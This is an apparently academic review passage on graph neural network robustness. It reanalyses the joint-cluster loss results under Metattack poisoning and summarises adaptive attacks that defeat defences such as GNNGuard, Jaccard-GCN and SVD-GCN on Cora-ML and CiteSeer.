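Label smoothing, a standard remedy for overconfidence, instead replaces the target (0, 1) with something like (0.1, 0.9), so the loss rises if the model becomes too sure. The table compares the three losses for a node in the example cluster, assuming the model predicts the cluster label perfectly. It shows one of the two halves of the joint-cluster loss.

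| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Joint-cluster loss | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 0.663 | 0.336 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.606 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.510 | 0.470 |

Raising the predicted probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the cross-entropy and the joint-cluster loss by the same amount, but raises the loss with label smoothing. So if models trained with the joint-cluster loss make less confident predictions, softer targets alone can't explain why.

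The cluster's mix of classes also leaves the class term unchanged. Miao and colleagues prefer clusters whose nodes don't all share a class, because they think varied labels temper the decision about each node. But a more varied cluster changes only what the model has to predict in the cluster term.

One of the two remaining candidates is the cluster input. The classifier receives the average of the cluster's labelled nodes along with the node's own representation, and when the two point to different classes, it may well output a probability in between. This would make predictions less confident where the evidence conflicts, as it likely does for attacked nodes.

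The other candidate is the added task of predicting the cluster label. All nodes in a cluster share the same cluster label and the same cluster representation $\bar z_m$, so on Cora with five clusters there are only five labels to learn, and the classifier could predict them from $\bar z_m$ alone. Because $\bar z_m$ is an average of node representations, the classifier can only use it to tell two clusters apart if their averages differ. The task therefore pushes the encoder to keep the clusters separate, which leaves the weights less freedom to fit the labels of a few training nodes. This agrees with a plot by Miao and colleagues in which an eight-layer GCN trained with their loss forms more compact groups of papers than one trained with cross-entropy.

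The ablations suggest that giving the model the cluster as an input isn't enough, since doing so without also training it to predict the cluster label gave no stable gain in accuracy. They did not include a model that predicts the cluster label without receiving the cluster as an input.

The derivation also suggests that the $c\times c$ output may not be necessary. For a given cluster, the cluster label doesn't depend on the node's own class, so the targets contain no relationship between the two for the matrix to learn. A model could predict the class and the cluster label separately, with $c$ probabilities for each, and multiply them. For any one node, it could reach the same minimum loss, and the loss would become the sum of two plain cross-entropies. Miao and colleagues themselves propose a version with $2c$ outputs to save memory and time when there are many classes. On ogbn-arxiv, it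 would need 80 outputs instead of 1,600. Such a model would resemble the partitioning task of You and colleagues, except that it would predict the cluster's mix of classes instead of an arbitrary number and would still use the cluster's average when classifying a node.

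## How much does the joint-cluster loss gain over cross-entropy under attack?

On poisoned graphs, models trained with the joint-cluster loss are usually a few percentage points more accurate than models trained with cross-entropy. In the main experiment, Miao and colleagues used Metattack to change between 5% and 25% of the edges in Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Polblogs. They kept only the largest connected part of each graph and split its nodes at random, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They trained the GCN, SGC and GAT with each loss. SGC is a GCN without the non-linear functions, which leaves it with a single weight matrix. GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

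The table gives percentage accuracy at three of the five budgets, first with cross-entropy and then with the joint-cluster loss.

| Graph | Edges changed | GCN | SGC | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5% | 76.80 → 78.84 | 76.28 → 78.76 | 80.24 → 80.76 |
| Cora | 15% | 64.21 → 72.24 | 65.05 → 71.93 | 70.55 → 71.63 |
| Cora | 25% | 48.98 → 53.89 | 51.18 → 53.44 | 53.38 → 55.46 |
| CiteSeer | 5% | 69.96 → 70.15 | 71.87 → 72.72 | 72.03 → 73.96 |
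| CiteSeer | 15% | 64.32 → 67.23 | 65.01 → 67.59 | 67.99 → 70.39 |
| CiteSeer | 25% | 56.22 → 61.54 | 55.94 → 61.75 | 59.60 → 60.74 |
| PubMed | 5% | 83.09 → 83.17 | 78.12 → 83.07 | 82.27 → 82.97 |
| PubMed | 15% | 78.31 → 78.71 | 67.16 → 78.85 | 78.24 → 80.08 |
| PubMed | 25% | 74.51 → 75.05 | 61.10 → 75.05 | 73.01 → 75.61 |
| Polblogs | 5% | 72.70 → 78.37 | 74.44 → 78.70 | 76.56 → 78.65 |
| Polblogs | 15% | 67.92 → 70.53 | 55.99 → 72.64 | 61.13 → 69.04 |
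| Polblogs | 25% | 56.17 → 64.87 | 52.02 → 61.67 | 49.46 → 52.04 |

The joint-cluster loss beat cross-entropy in all 60 comparisons across graphs, budgets and models, with a median gain of 2.4 points. In nine comparisons, the gain was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations, so those nine mean little individually.

The gains vary a lot between graphs. A GCN gained 8 points on Cora at a budget of 15%, but at most 0.6 points on PubMed at any budget.

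### The average gain is smaller than stated

Miao and colleagues summarise these results as average "absolute improvements" of 2.2%, 3.1%, 8.6%, 6.7% and 8.9% at the five budgets. Averaging the twelve differences at each budget gives lower figures than theirs for the heavier attacks.

| Edges changed | Stated gain | Mean gain in points | Mean relative gain | Mean gain in points, without SGC on PubMed and Polblogs |
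|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.3% | 2.1 |
| 15% | 8.6 | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 4.0 | 7.0% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 8.9 | 5.0 | 8.9% | 3.6 |

The mismatch probably arises because the stated averages mix percentage points with relative gains. An increase in accuracy from 50% to 55% is a gain of 5 points, or 10% in relative terms. The stated figures for 15% and 25% match the relative gains, those for 5% and 10% are close to the gains in points, and the one for 20% matches neither. Miao and colleagues give the same averages and table in the preprint and in the conference paper on OpenReview, so a later correction does not explain the mismatch. Their averages for clean graphs are also relative. The 1.47% improvement they report for the GCN over five graphs is a gain of 1.1 points.

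They also conclude that the gain increases with the budget. The increase isn't steady, even in their own figures, where the gain falls from 8.6 to 6.7 between budgets of 15% and 20%. The claim holds better for the GCN alone, whose gains, averaged across the four graphs, were 2.0, 2.0, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.9 points.

SGC on PubMed and Polblogs accounts for ten of the 60 comparisons but 44% of the total gain. On PubMed at the 25% budget, the joint-cluster loss raised SGC from 61.10% to 75.05%, but a GCN trained with plain cross-entropy reached 74.51%. Switching to a GCN would therefore give nearly the same benefit on PubMed. One possible reason for SGC's gain is extra capacity, since the joint-cluster version puts a separate classifier on top of the encoder, while SGC normally has only one weight matrix.

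### Random edges do less harm, and the loss recovers less

Miao and colleagues repeated the comparison on graphs with randomly added edges, from 20% to 100% of the original number. The joint-cluster loss again beat cross-entropy in every case, but usually not by much. SGC on PubMed and Polblogs gained between 5 and 19 points, which accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. The mean gain across all other combinations was 0.8 points.

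On Cora, a GCN's accuracy was similar after random additions doubled the number of edges (71.47%) and after Metattack changed 10% of the edges (70.12%). The joint-cluster loss added 1.6 points with the random edges and 4.5 points under Metattack.

This difference might arise because the two kinds of poisoning do harm in different ways. Zügner and Günnemann found that most of Metattack's harm comes through the weights the model learns, so a loss that keeps the weights from fitting a few training labels too closely could undo part of that harm. Random edges are not chosen to distort the weights, and their harm probably comes more from averaging over false neighbours, which the loss does not change. Miao and colleagues tested only poisoning, and an evasion test, with clean training and an attack afterwards, would help check this explanation.

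### How much of the gain is there without an attack?

The robustness results do not include an unattacked graph, so they do not show how much of the gain is protection against Metattack and how much is a general improvement in accuracy. The nearest substitute is the experiment on clean graphs with Kipf and Welling's split, where the joint-cluster loss raised the GCN's accuracy from 81.70% to 83.51% on Cora, from 71.43% to 72.97% on CiteSeer and from 79.06% to 79.80% on PubMed. On Cora, the gain of 2.0 points at a 5% attack budget is therefore hardly larger than the gain of 1.8 points without an attack, but the gain of 8.0 points at 15% is clearly larger.

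The comparison is rough because the experiments use different numbers of labels. The clean experiments use Kipf and Welling's split, which has 140 labelled nodes on Cora and 60 on PubMed, while the poisoned experiments label 10% of the nodes, or about 250 and 1,970. A model with more labels is less likely to overfit, which might be why the GCN gained so little on poisoned PubMed. Evidence for this explanation is mixed. When the clean experiments used five labels per class instead of twenty, the gain rose from 1.5 to 3.1 points on CiteSeer and from 0.7 to 1.6 on PubMed, but fell from 1.8 to 0.6 on Cora.

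The joint-cluster loss rarely lowers accuracy on clean data, whereas edge filters often do. One exception is GCNII, a much deeper network, whose accuracy on Cora fell from 85.35% to 84.78%. The results for GAT on CiteSeer are inconsistent. The joint-cluster loss beats cross-entropy by 71.61% to 71.06% in the main comparison, but an appendix gives it 70.18%, which is below cross-entropy.

### A model without edges often does better

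The robustness experiment compares the joint-cluster loss only with cross-entropy. It includes no other defence and no model that ignores the edges, although Miao and colleagues trained such a model on clean graphs.

The Pro-GNN study includes a suitable baseline, a GCN without edges, which reached 62.1% accuracy on Cora, 63.8% on CiteSeer and 84.1% on PubMed. It used the same largest connected components and the same share of training nodes as the joint-cluster study. Attacks on the edges cannot change these figures, so the two studies need not have used the same attacked graphs for this comparison. Different random splits could still shift it by a percentage point or more.

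On Cora and CiteSeer, all three models with the joint-cluster loss beat this baseline when Metattack changed up to 15% of the edges, but fell below it at 20% and 25%. The gap on Cora at 25% was between 7 and 9 points, while on CiteSeer it was as small as 2 points, which is within the noise. On PubMed, no model trained with the joint-cluster loss reached the baseline's 84.1% at any budget, even 5%, so a defender who expected an attack there would have done better to discard the citations.

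A direct ranking against Pro-GNN would require the same attacked graphs and splits in both studies. The graphs seem at least similar, because the accuracies of the undefended GCNs on the three citation graphs differ by less than a point between the studies at attack budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%. At 20%, however, the GCN of Miao and colleagues was 6 points lower on Cora and 7 points lower on CiteSeer than in the Pro-GNN study, and at 25% it was 7 points higher on Polblogs.

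Both studies used DeepRobust, a software library of attacks and defences. According to its documentation page *Graph Dataset*, the library's ready-made poisoned graphs come from the original Metattack code and one particular random split. DeepRobust also contains its own implementation of the attack. Miao and colleagues write that they generated their graphs with this implementation, which suggests that they did not use the ready-made graphs from the Pro-GNN study. They do not state which random split they used. The split matters because Metattack optimises its changes against a specific set of training labels, so a model trained on other nodes faces an attack partly optimised for different labels.

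Small differences in set-up may have large effects here. In *About Accuracy rate*, a question to the library's maintainers, songshuhan (2022) reported 51% for Pro-GNN and 43% for the GCN on Cora with 25% of edges changed, compared with published figures of 69.7% and 47.5%. This is one user's unverified result, and the user suspected the parameter settings, but it is a reason not to rank defences across papers by differences of a few points. No one seems to have independently replicated the joint-cluster results.

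### Better calibration is not enough to explain it

Miao and colleagues argue that cross-entropy makes a model overconfident and that attackers exploit this. They tested the first claim by measuring the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. If a group's average confidence is 90% and 80% of its predictions are correct, its gap is 10 points.

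The joint-cluster loss lowered a GCN's calibration error from 10.18% to 6.82% on PubMed and from 1.28% to 0.47% on ogbn-arxiv. Yet the GCN gained almost nothing under attack on PubMed. If overconfidence were the main weakness that Metattack exploits, cutting calibration error by a third should have helped more. This evidence is not conclusive, because calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the calibration and attack tests may have used different numbers of labels.

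### What the ablations point to

Miao and colleagues tested several variants of the method that could help explain where the gain comes from, but only on clean graphs. In one, the classifier receives the cluster's average representation as usual but predicts only the node's own class. In another, called cluster mixup, each cluster's average representation and label become an extra training example for an ordinary classifier. A third keeps the joint-cluster loss but replaces METIS with k-means, which clusters nodes by their features. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent.

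| Training | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.70 | 71.43 | 79.06 |
| Cluster as input, ordinary target | 81.56 | 70.08 | 79.37 |
| Cluster mixup | 82.43 | 71.68 | 79.36 |
| Joint-cluster loss, k-means | 82.43 | 72.18 | 79.35 |
| Joint-cluster loss, METIS | 83.51 | 72.97 | 79.80 |

(In the direct comparison with k-means, METIS scored 72.79% on CiteSeer.)

Giving a GNN only the cluster as an extra input, without the joint-cluster loss, lowered accuracy in 15 of 20 cases across four GNNs and five graphs. For a plain neural network that receives only a node's features, adding the same input raised accuracy on all five graphs and produced between 66% and 93% of the full method's gain. On Cora, for example, accuracy rose from 58.65% to 64.27% with the input and to 67.19% with the joint-cluster loss. The difference makes sense because the plain network has no other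 access to the graph, whereas a GCN already averages over neighboring nodes.

For a GCN, most of the gain on clean graphs depends on the extra prediction task. Mixup, which also makes the model fit mixed labels, achieved about 40% of the full gain on Cora and PubMed but only 16% on CiteSeer.

The type of cluster matters less than the argument for METIS suggests. K-means still achieved 40% of the gain, even though it cuts nearly half of Cora's edges and METIS cuts only 7%.

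The clusters on the two largest graphs, Yelp (about 717,000 nodes) and Amazon (about 1.6 million), are random. Miao and colleagues measured micro-F1 there, an accuracy score for nodes that can belong to several classes. The joint-cluster loss still raised it by between 0.3 and 0.6 points in five of six comparisons and lowered it by 0.1 in the other. A random cluster has roughly the class mix of the batch it comes from, so it provides little information about any particular node. (One of the three models, Cluster-GCN, builds its batches from connected regions, so its random clusters may still be partly local.)

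Results on ogbn-arxiv point the same way, as accuracy was stable when the number of clusters varied from 1 to 500. With a single cluster, every node has the same cluster label and the same cluster representation. At least part of the gain on clean graphs therefore seems to be regularisation, with the second task limiting overfitting whether or not the clusters are meaningful. But the gains on these large graphs are only about half a point, and regularisation need not explain the larger gains elsewhere. On the clean heterophilic graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, a GCN gained 9.6 and 7.8 points, far more than on Cora.

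None of these variants shows what protects a model on a poisoned graph. The cluster input adds nothing to a GCN on clean data, but it could help once false edges have corrupted a node's own neighbourhood. The ranking of the clustering methods could also change, because METIS has to partition the attacked graph, while k-means clusters built from the original features don't depend on the edges. K-means might therefore overtake METIS at large attack budgets, except on Polblogs, where the nodes have no features.

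The most informative control would replace the clusters with random ones. If a GCN on Cora at the 15% budget kept most of its 8-point gain, the protection would have to come from regularisation rather than the "reliable reference signal" that Miao and colleagues credit. If the gain disappeared, their explanation would be much stronger.

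## What remains of these defences when the attacker knows them?

Nearly all the results so far come from transfer attacks, computed against an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead built attacks for each defence they tested. None of the defences was as robust as its original paper claimed, and most were little or no more robust than an undefended GCN.

### Why transfer attacks overstate robustness

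Let $\Phi$ be the set of graphs that the attacker can reach within the budget, and let $\mathrm{acc}_D(\tilde A)$ be the accuracy of the defended model on an altered graph $\tilde A$. The defender wants to know the lowest accuracy over all of $\Phi$. A transfer attack looks for the graph $\tilde A_{\mathrm{GCN}}$ that does the most harm to a GCN and measures the defence on that graph alone, so

$$\min_{\tilde A\in\Phi}\mathrm{acc}_D(\tilde A)\;\le\;\mathrm{acc}_D(\tilde A_{\mathrm{GCN}}).$$

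Transfer and adaptive attacks do similar damage if the same edges harm both the undefended GCN and the defended model. A similarity filter makes their effects differ because it removes the kind of edge that works best against a GCN. Jaccard-GCN, for example, discards four false neighbours that share no words with a node but keeps four that each share one. Both attacks add four edges, but a transfer attack is not designed to favour the second set.

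The recent benchmark by Ngo and colleagues gives an idea of how much less effective an attack becomes when it is transferred to a different model. It includes a naive attack, L¹D-RND, which uses no gradients and picks edges by the degree and features of the nodes they connect. L¹D-RND ranked last of seven attacks against undefended models on homophilic graphs. Against defended models, it misled the most targets in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. One explanation is that the other attacks were mostly optimised against a different model.

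### Choosing and tuning the seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by whether they improve the graph, the training or the architecture, and then into finer categories. They picked one defence from most categories, usually the most cited, and two from the category that includes Jaccard-GCN. They chose the defences before running any experiments, so they could not favour ones that turned out to be easy to break.

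Three of the seven rely on similar features: Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN. The other four work differently:

- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the main patterns of links and discards the rest.
- GRAND averages features over several steps of the graph and hides some of them at random. It then trains a plain neural network to make consistent predictions for different random versions.
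- RGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector and gives less weight to features with high variance.
- Soft-Median-GDC uses robust aggregation.

The tests used Cora-ML and CiteSeer, with five random splits of each graph into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. Attacks on the whole graph could change up to 15% of the edges. For attacks on single nodes, the researchers drew 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, and let the attacker change up to twice as many edges as the target had. They ran both kinds of attack as poisoning and as evasion.

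Many defences did badly with the settings recommended in their own papers, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each one to resist adaptive attacks better without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way, which makes it a harder baseline to beat than the GCN in most papers on defences.

The researchers then tested each defence against several attacks. For evasion on the whole graph, they used PGD and FGA, a quick method that flips the edges with the largest gradients. For poisoning, they reused the graphs from the evasion attacks and added Metattack and a new attack, Meta-PGD, which applies PGD to Metattack's gradients. Against single nodes, the most effective method was often a brute-force search that tries every possible change of one edge, keeps the best and repeats. At each budget, they counted only the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks reached.

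For comparison, they also computed non-adaptive attacks on a GCN with common settings and transferred them to the defences. For attacks on the whole graph, they transferred whichever one had hurt the GCN most. This test was already slightly harder than usual, because most papers transfer only one attack.

### Adapting an attack to a defence

An adaptive attack solves the same optimisation problem as any other attack, but uses the defended model in place of the undefended one. This is difficult because many defences contain steps that provide no useful gradients. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes every edge at or below its similarity threshold. Slightly increasing the weight of such an edge does not change the output, so the gradient for that edge is zero.

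Jaccard-GCN's rule is easy to get around because it is known and depends only on the features, so the attacker can restrict the search to edges that pass it. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a first working attack in about half an hour. If a threshold sits deeper inside the network, they recommend switching it off while computing gradients, so that every edge has a gradient. The threshold must be restored for the final test, because the attack might otherwise succeed only against the simplified model.

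SVD-GCN took about three days. Its low-rank approximation filters out many of the edges that Nettack would add, and differentiating through the approximation gives unstable gradients. Write $\delta A$ for the attacker's changes and $\mathrm{LRA}$ for the approximation. The researchers replaced the troublesome step by

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ \mathrm{Weight}(A),$$

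where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The weight of an edge measures how well it fits the main patterns of the clean graph, and so how likely it is to survive the approximation. Since $\mathrm{LRA}(A)$ does not depend on the attacker's changes, the attack never has to differentiate through the decomposition.

Other defences add terms to the training loss. The attacker can include the same terms in the attack loss and look for false edges that also satisfy them. If a term encourages feature smoothness, for instance, the attacker would favour false edges between nodes with similar features.

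Attacking Pro-GNN, which has several such terms, still took a good deal of trial and error. The first perturbations from PGD worked as poison only if the model later trained from the same random seed, so Mujkanovic and colleagues trained several copies with different seeds and used a randomly chosen copy at each step of the attack. They left the nuclear norm out of these copies because it made training very slow. They also left it out when differentiating through training, and started Meta-PGD from a strong perturbation found on a GCN. The attack succeeded only with all these adjustments together.

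The choice of attack loss also matters, because a higher cross-entropy does not always mean more mistakes. In a two-class problem, lowering the probability of a node's true class from 0.55 to 0.45 flips its prediction and raises the cross-entropy by 0.20. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 raises the cross-entropy by 2.30 but flips nothing, because the node is already misclassified. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will therefore use part of its budget on nodes that are already misclassified.

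A loss that levels off avoids this waste. Mujkanovic and colleagues used one that passes each node's classification margin through tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Moving a margin from 0.3 to −0.3 raises this loss by 0.58, but moving it from −3 to −5 raises it by only 0.005. The attack therefore concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary.

Knowing the defence does not guarantee a strong attack. The SVD-GCN paper tested its defence with an adaptive attack that could make fractional changes all over the adjacency matrix. This attack did less damage than the later one, which could only add or remove whole edges. The GNNGuard paper tried a version of Metattack that added the similarity of two nodes to the score of the edge between them. With 20% of Cora's edges changed, a GNN called GIN still reached 71.4% accuracy with GNNGuard, compared with 65.3% without it. But an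 attack that rewards similarity may choose edges between similar nodes that do little harm. A stronger attack would directly maximise the damage to the GNN that GNNGuard protects.

### RAUC measures how long the graph stays useful

An accuracy figure applies to a single attack budget, and the ranking of two defences may change with the budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced the relative area under the curve (RAUC) to summarise the whole curve of accuracy against budget in one number.

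Let $c(b)$ be the lowest accuracy that any attack reached with budget $b$, and let $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ be the accuracy of an MLP, which ignores the graph. Then

$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c)=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\,db,\qquad c(b_0)=a_{\mathrm{MLP}}.$$

The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to that of the MLP. Beyond that point the defender would do better to ignore the graph, so it makes no sense to give a model credit for beating a GCN. The score is then scaled so that 0 corresponds to the MLP and 1 to perfect accuracy at every budget.

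Suppose the MLP is 64% accurate. Model A's accuracy falls in a straight line from 84% on the clean graph to 64% at a budget of 5%. The area between its curve and the MLP's line is a triangle of size $\tfrac12\cdot 5\cdot 20=50$ before scaling. Model B's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 64% at a budget of 6%, which gives $\tfrac12\cdot 6\cdot 16=48$. Model B is more accurate than Model A at every budget between 3% and 6%, but it scores lower because it is four points less accurate on the clean graph.

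The score for attacks on single nodes was the ordinary area under the curve, with the share of targets still classified correctly in place of accuracy. These attacks cause nearly every target to be misclassified within the largest budget, so the area measures how much budget they need.

### The gains of similarity defences mostly disappear

Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive attacks, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a relative drop in the area under the curve, not a fall of 40 percentage points in accuracy. Because RAUC counts only accuracy above the MLP's, the same loss of accuracy looks larger in relative terms.

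Mujkanovic and colleagues also applied the strongest whole-graph attack on each model to every other model. The table gives each model's RAUC on Cora-ML under three attacks: the one made for the GCN, the strongest one made for any other model, and the one made for the model itself. A lower RAUC means a more damaging attack.

| Model | Poisoning, made for GCN | Poisoning, strongest from another model | Poisoning, adaptive | Evasion, made for GCN | Evasion, strongest from another model | Evasion, adaptive |
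|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 0.10 | 0.12 | – | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

GNNGuard is the clearest example of this problem. It scored 0.26 against poisoning made for the GCN, the best of any defence and more than twice the GCN's own 0.12, but only 0.10 against poisoning made for GNNGuard. Under evasion, its score fell from 0.39 to 0.15, well below the GCN's 0.21. Anyone testing with transfer attacks alone would have chosen GNNGuard over the GCN, which is in fact harder to attack.

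Adaptive attacks cut Jaccard-GCN's score by half under poisoning and by 42% under evasion, where it also ended below the GCN baseline. Pro-GNN's score fell less, by 29% and 22%, but it was only slightly ahead of the GCN under attacks made for the GCN, and the adaptive attacks brought it level.

This is much smaller than the 22-point lead over the GCN in Pro-GNN's own paper. Part of the difference probably comes from the tuned baseline. RAUC also includes only part of that lead, because the GCN's accuracy had by then fallen well below that of a model without edges.

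SVD-GCN's score fell especially far, to 0.02 in both settings. Poisoning 2.5% of the edges reduced its accuracy to 24%, and changing 5% of them after training reduced it to 9%. An undefended GCN stays above 70% on the same graph under the same budgets. The edges that were effective against SVD-GCN lead to hubs, which the low-rank approximation keeps. The nodes that the attack connected had an average degree of 19.9, compared with about 2 in the attack on the GCN.

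GRAND did better, scoring 0.13 and 0.23. This is only a little above the GCN, but GRAND did well on CiteSeer, where Mujkanovic and colleagues consider it a good choice. GRAND has no explicit rule for separating genuine edges from false ones, which may make it harder for an attacker to find edges that bypass the defence. Of the seven defences, only Soft-Median-GDC clearly beat the GCN under evasion on Cora-ML.

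Across both graphs, almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN, and most of the rest made no meaningful difference. The results for single-node attacks were much the same.

The seven defences' RAUC on Cora-ML falls by an average of about 44% in each setting when the adaptive attack replaces the attack made for the GCN. The average drop is still about 36% without SVD-GCN, so that defence's collapse explains only part of it.

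In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and setting, the adaptive attack was the most effective, although it sometimes tied with another after rounding. The exception was the GCN itself under poisoning, where the attack made for Pro-GNN did more damage. That attack also transferred well to other models, perhaps because the researchers built it to work on several copies of Pro-GNN at once.

Models with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to have higher RAUC, so the results showed no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Some of this correlation follows from the definition of RAUC, because the curve starts at the clean accuracy. The finding is still some evidence against the idea that a defence must give up accuracy on clean data to protect a model.

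### Getting past a similarity rule

A similarity threshold limits which false edges an attacker can add, but usually leaves plenty. If only 1% of Cora's 3.7 million node pairs passed the threshold, an attacker with a budget of about 250 edges could still choose from about 37,000. The most damaging of these will do less damage to a GCN than the most damaging of all pairs, but they only need to do enough for the attack to succeed.

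The attacks on Jaccard-GCN beat its filter almost entirely by adding edges that the filter let through. In attacks on the whole graph, only 0.1% of the changes were deletions, the same share as for the GCN. In attacks on single nodes, the share was 2.6% for Jaccard-GCN and 2.3% for the GCN.

That explains why the filter stops helping, but not why Jaccard-GCN did worse than a GCN under evasion. This is probably because the filter also deletes genuine edges. In the small example with two real neighbours, flipping the plain mean takes four false neighbours, but only three once the filter has removed a real one.

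Raising the threshold helps only partly, because an attacker who knows the new threshold can add edges that score just above it. *PEANUT* (2026), which introduces a new attack, tested Jaccard filters with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 on Cora. The higher threshold removed more of the added edges, but it also reduced accuracy on the clean graph, where the model reached 86% without a filter.

GNNGuard has no fixed threshold on similarity, so the attacker has two ways around it. In the earlier example, two real neighbours with similarity 0.4 and four false ones with 0.05 gave a weighted mean of +0.66. If the attacker instead finds four false neighbours with similarity 0.4, all six neighbours get the same weight of 1/7. The mean is then

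$$\frac{1+2-4}{7}\approx-0.14,$$

just as it would be without any defence.

The second way is to remove the genuine neighbours, because a dissimilar neighbour gets a small weight only while similar ones are present. If the attacker uses four changes to delete the edges to both genuine neighbours and add two false neighbours with similarity 0.05, each false neighbour has a weight of 1/3, as does the node itself, and the mean is −0.33. GNNGuard's pruning step could still cut the false edges, but it also uses relative weights.

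The adaptive attacks also deleted edges. In attacks on single nodes, 13.9% of the changes aimed at GNNGuard removed an edge, about six times the share for the GCN. In attacks on the whole graph, the share was 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for the GCN. Most changes still added edges, so finding false neighbours that pass as similar probably mattered more than removing edges.

The same reasoning applies to Pro-GNN's smoothness term. A false edge between papers with similar words adds little to that term, and if it also stays within a community, it barely raises the rank of the adjacency matrix. The attacker has to satisfy several conditions at once, which may be why Pro-GNN took more work to attack, but Pro-GNN was still not measurably more robust than a GCN.

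### A unit test made of attacked graphs

Building an adaptive attack takes skill and sometimes days of work. As an easier first check, Mujkanovic and colleagues published the graphs that their attacks had produced, so anyone can test a new defence on them without computing gradients. If even one graph removes the defence's advantage, the defence is not robust in the worst case.

The collection contains about 2,700 graphs, according to *GPromptShield* (2026), a paper on protecting pre-trained GNNs that users adapt with small learned "prompts". The graphs cover Cora-ML and CiteSeer, poisoning and evasion, five splits per model and budgets up to 15%. The paper calls the collection a minimal standard for evaluating adaptive robustness. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) used the graphs to compare a model called CSGNN with other defences, and reported each model's accuracy relative to a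 GCN.

The test can only show that a defence fails. For a new defence, every graph in the collection is a transfer attack, although the collection is more varied than attacks from Metattack or Nettack alone. Calling a good result "adaptive robustness" would therefore repeat the mistake the collection was meant to correct.

Mujkanovic and colleagues use SVD-GCN to warn that a defence can hold up against attacks made for other models and still fail against one made for it. On the graphs made for the other seven models, the most damaging attack leaves SVD-GCN with a RAUC of 0.14 under poisoning and 0.25 under evasion. Both scores are better than the GCN's worst results, 0.10 and 0.21. The attack made for SVD-GCN lowers its RAUC to 0.02.

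GNNGuard would do even better in such a test under evasion. Its worst score against attacks made for other models is 0.36, higher than for any of the others except Soft-Median-GDC. But against its own attack it scores 0.15, the second lowest of the eight. Attacks made for Jaccard-GCN only lower GNNGuard's evasion score from 0.39 to 0.36, even though both defences compare features, so knowing one similarity rule is evidently not enough to defeat another.

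The collection could also become a weaker test as people use it. Since the graphs are public, developers can tune a defence until it passes without making it more robust to edges outside the collection.

### How far the findings reach

The main experiments cover only Cora-ML and CiteSeer. Most of the defences do not scale to much larger graphs, though the researchers applied one adaptive attack to ogbn-arxiv, which has about 170,000 nodes. The defence that looked best differed between the two small graphs, so the ranking may not carry over to other data.

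These tests give the attacker full knowledge and limit only the number of changes. Few real attackers know that much, which helps defenders to a degree that depends on how much of the defence is secret. GNNGuard retained most of its advantage against evasion attacks made for other models, so an attacker may need access to something very close to the actual system. Secrecy protects Jaccard-GCN less, because its rule uses only the nodes' features, which a grey-box attacker already has. Anyone who suspects such a filter can avoid adding edges between papers with no words in common.

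A better attack could lower the scores further. Tuning each defence against the same attacks later used to test it may also have raised the scores a little.

The study left out adversarial training and related kinds of robust training, which account for ten of the 49 defences, so its discouraging average does not apply to them.

It did not test any defence that uses clusters either, and the attacks that Miao and colleagues ran on the joint-cluster loss were not designed to account for the clusters. An adaptive attack looks feasible. METIS gives no gradient, but everything after the partition is differentiable, including the cluster's average representation. The attacker could therefore keep the partition fixed while computing gradients, then run METIS again for the final test. If the clusters provide real protection, the gain over cross-entropy should survive such an attack. For now, the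 gain of 8 points on Cora at the 15% budget is untested against an adaptive attack, as GNNGuard's results were before anyone attacked GNNGuard directly.

### What re-tests from 2025 and 2026 add

More recent work has re-evaluated similarity defences, but no one seems to have repeated the adaptive tests on a comparable scale. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilic graphs. Changing one edge misled it on 5.0% of targets in evasion and 5.9% in poisoning, averaged over three graphs and seven attacks. On Cora, the optimised attacks misled it on 7% to 10% of targets, compared with 26% to 33% for an undefended GCN.

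Ngo and colleagues wanted to model a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's method, and they explicitly excluded attacks designed to get around a defence's core mechanism. Those numbers therefore don't show how well GNNGuard withstands an attacker who knows it. GNNGuard had already done well in such a setting in the earlier study, and both sets of results show that it blocks attacks made for other models.

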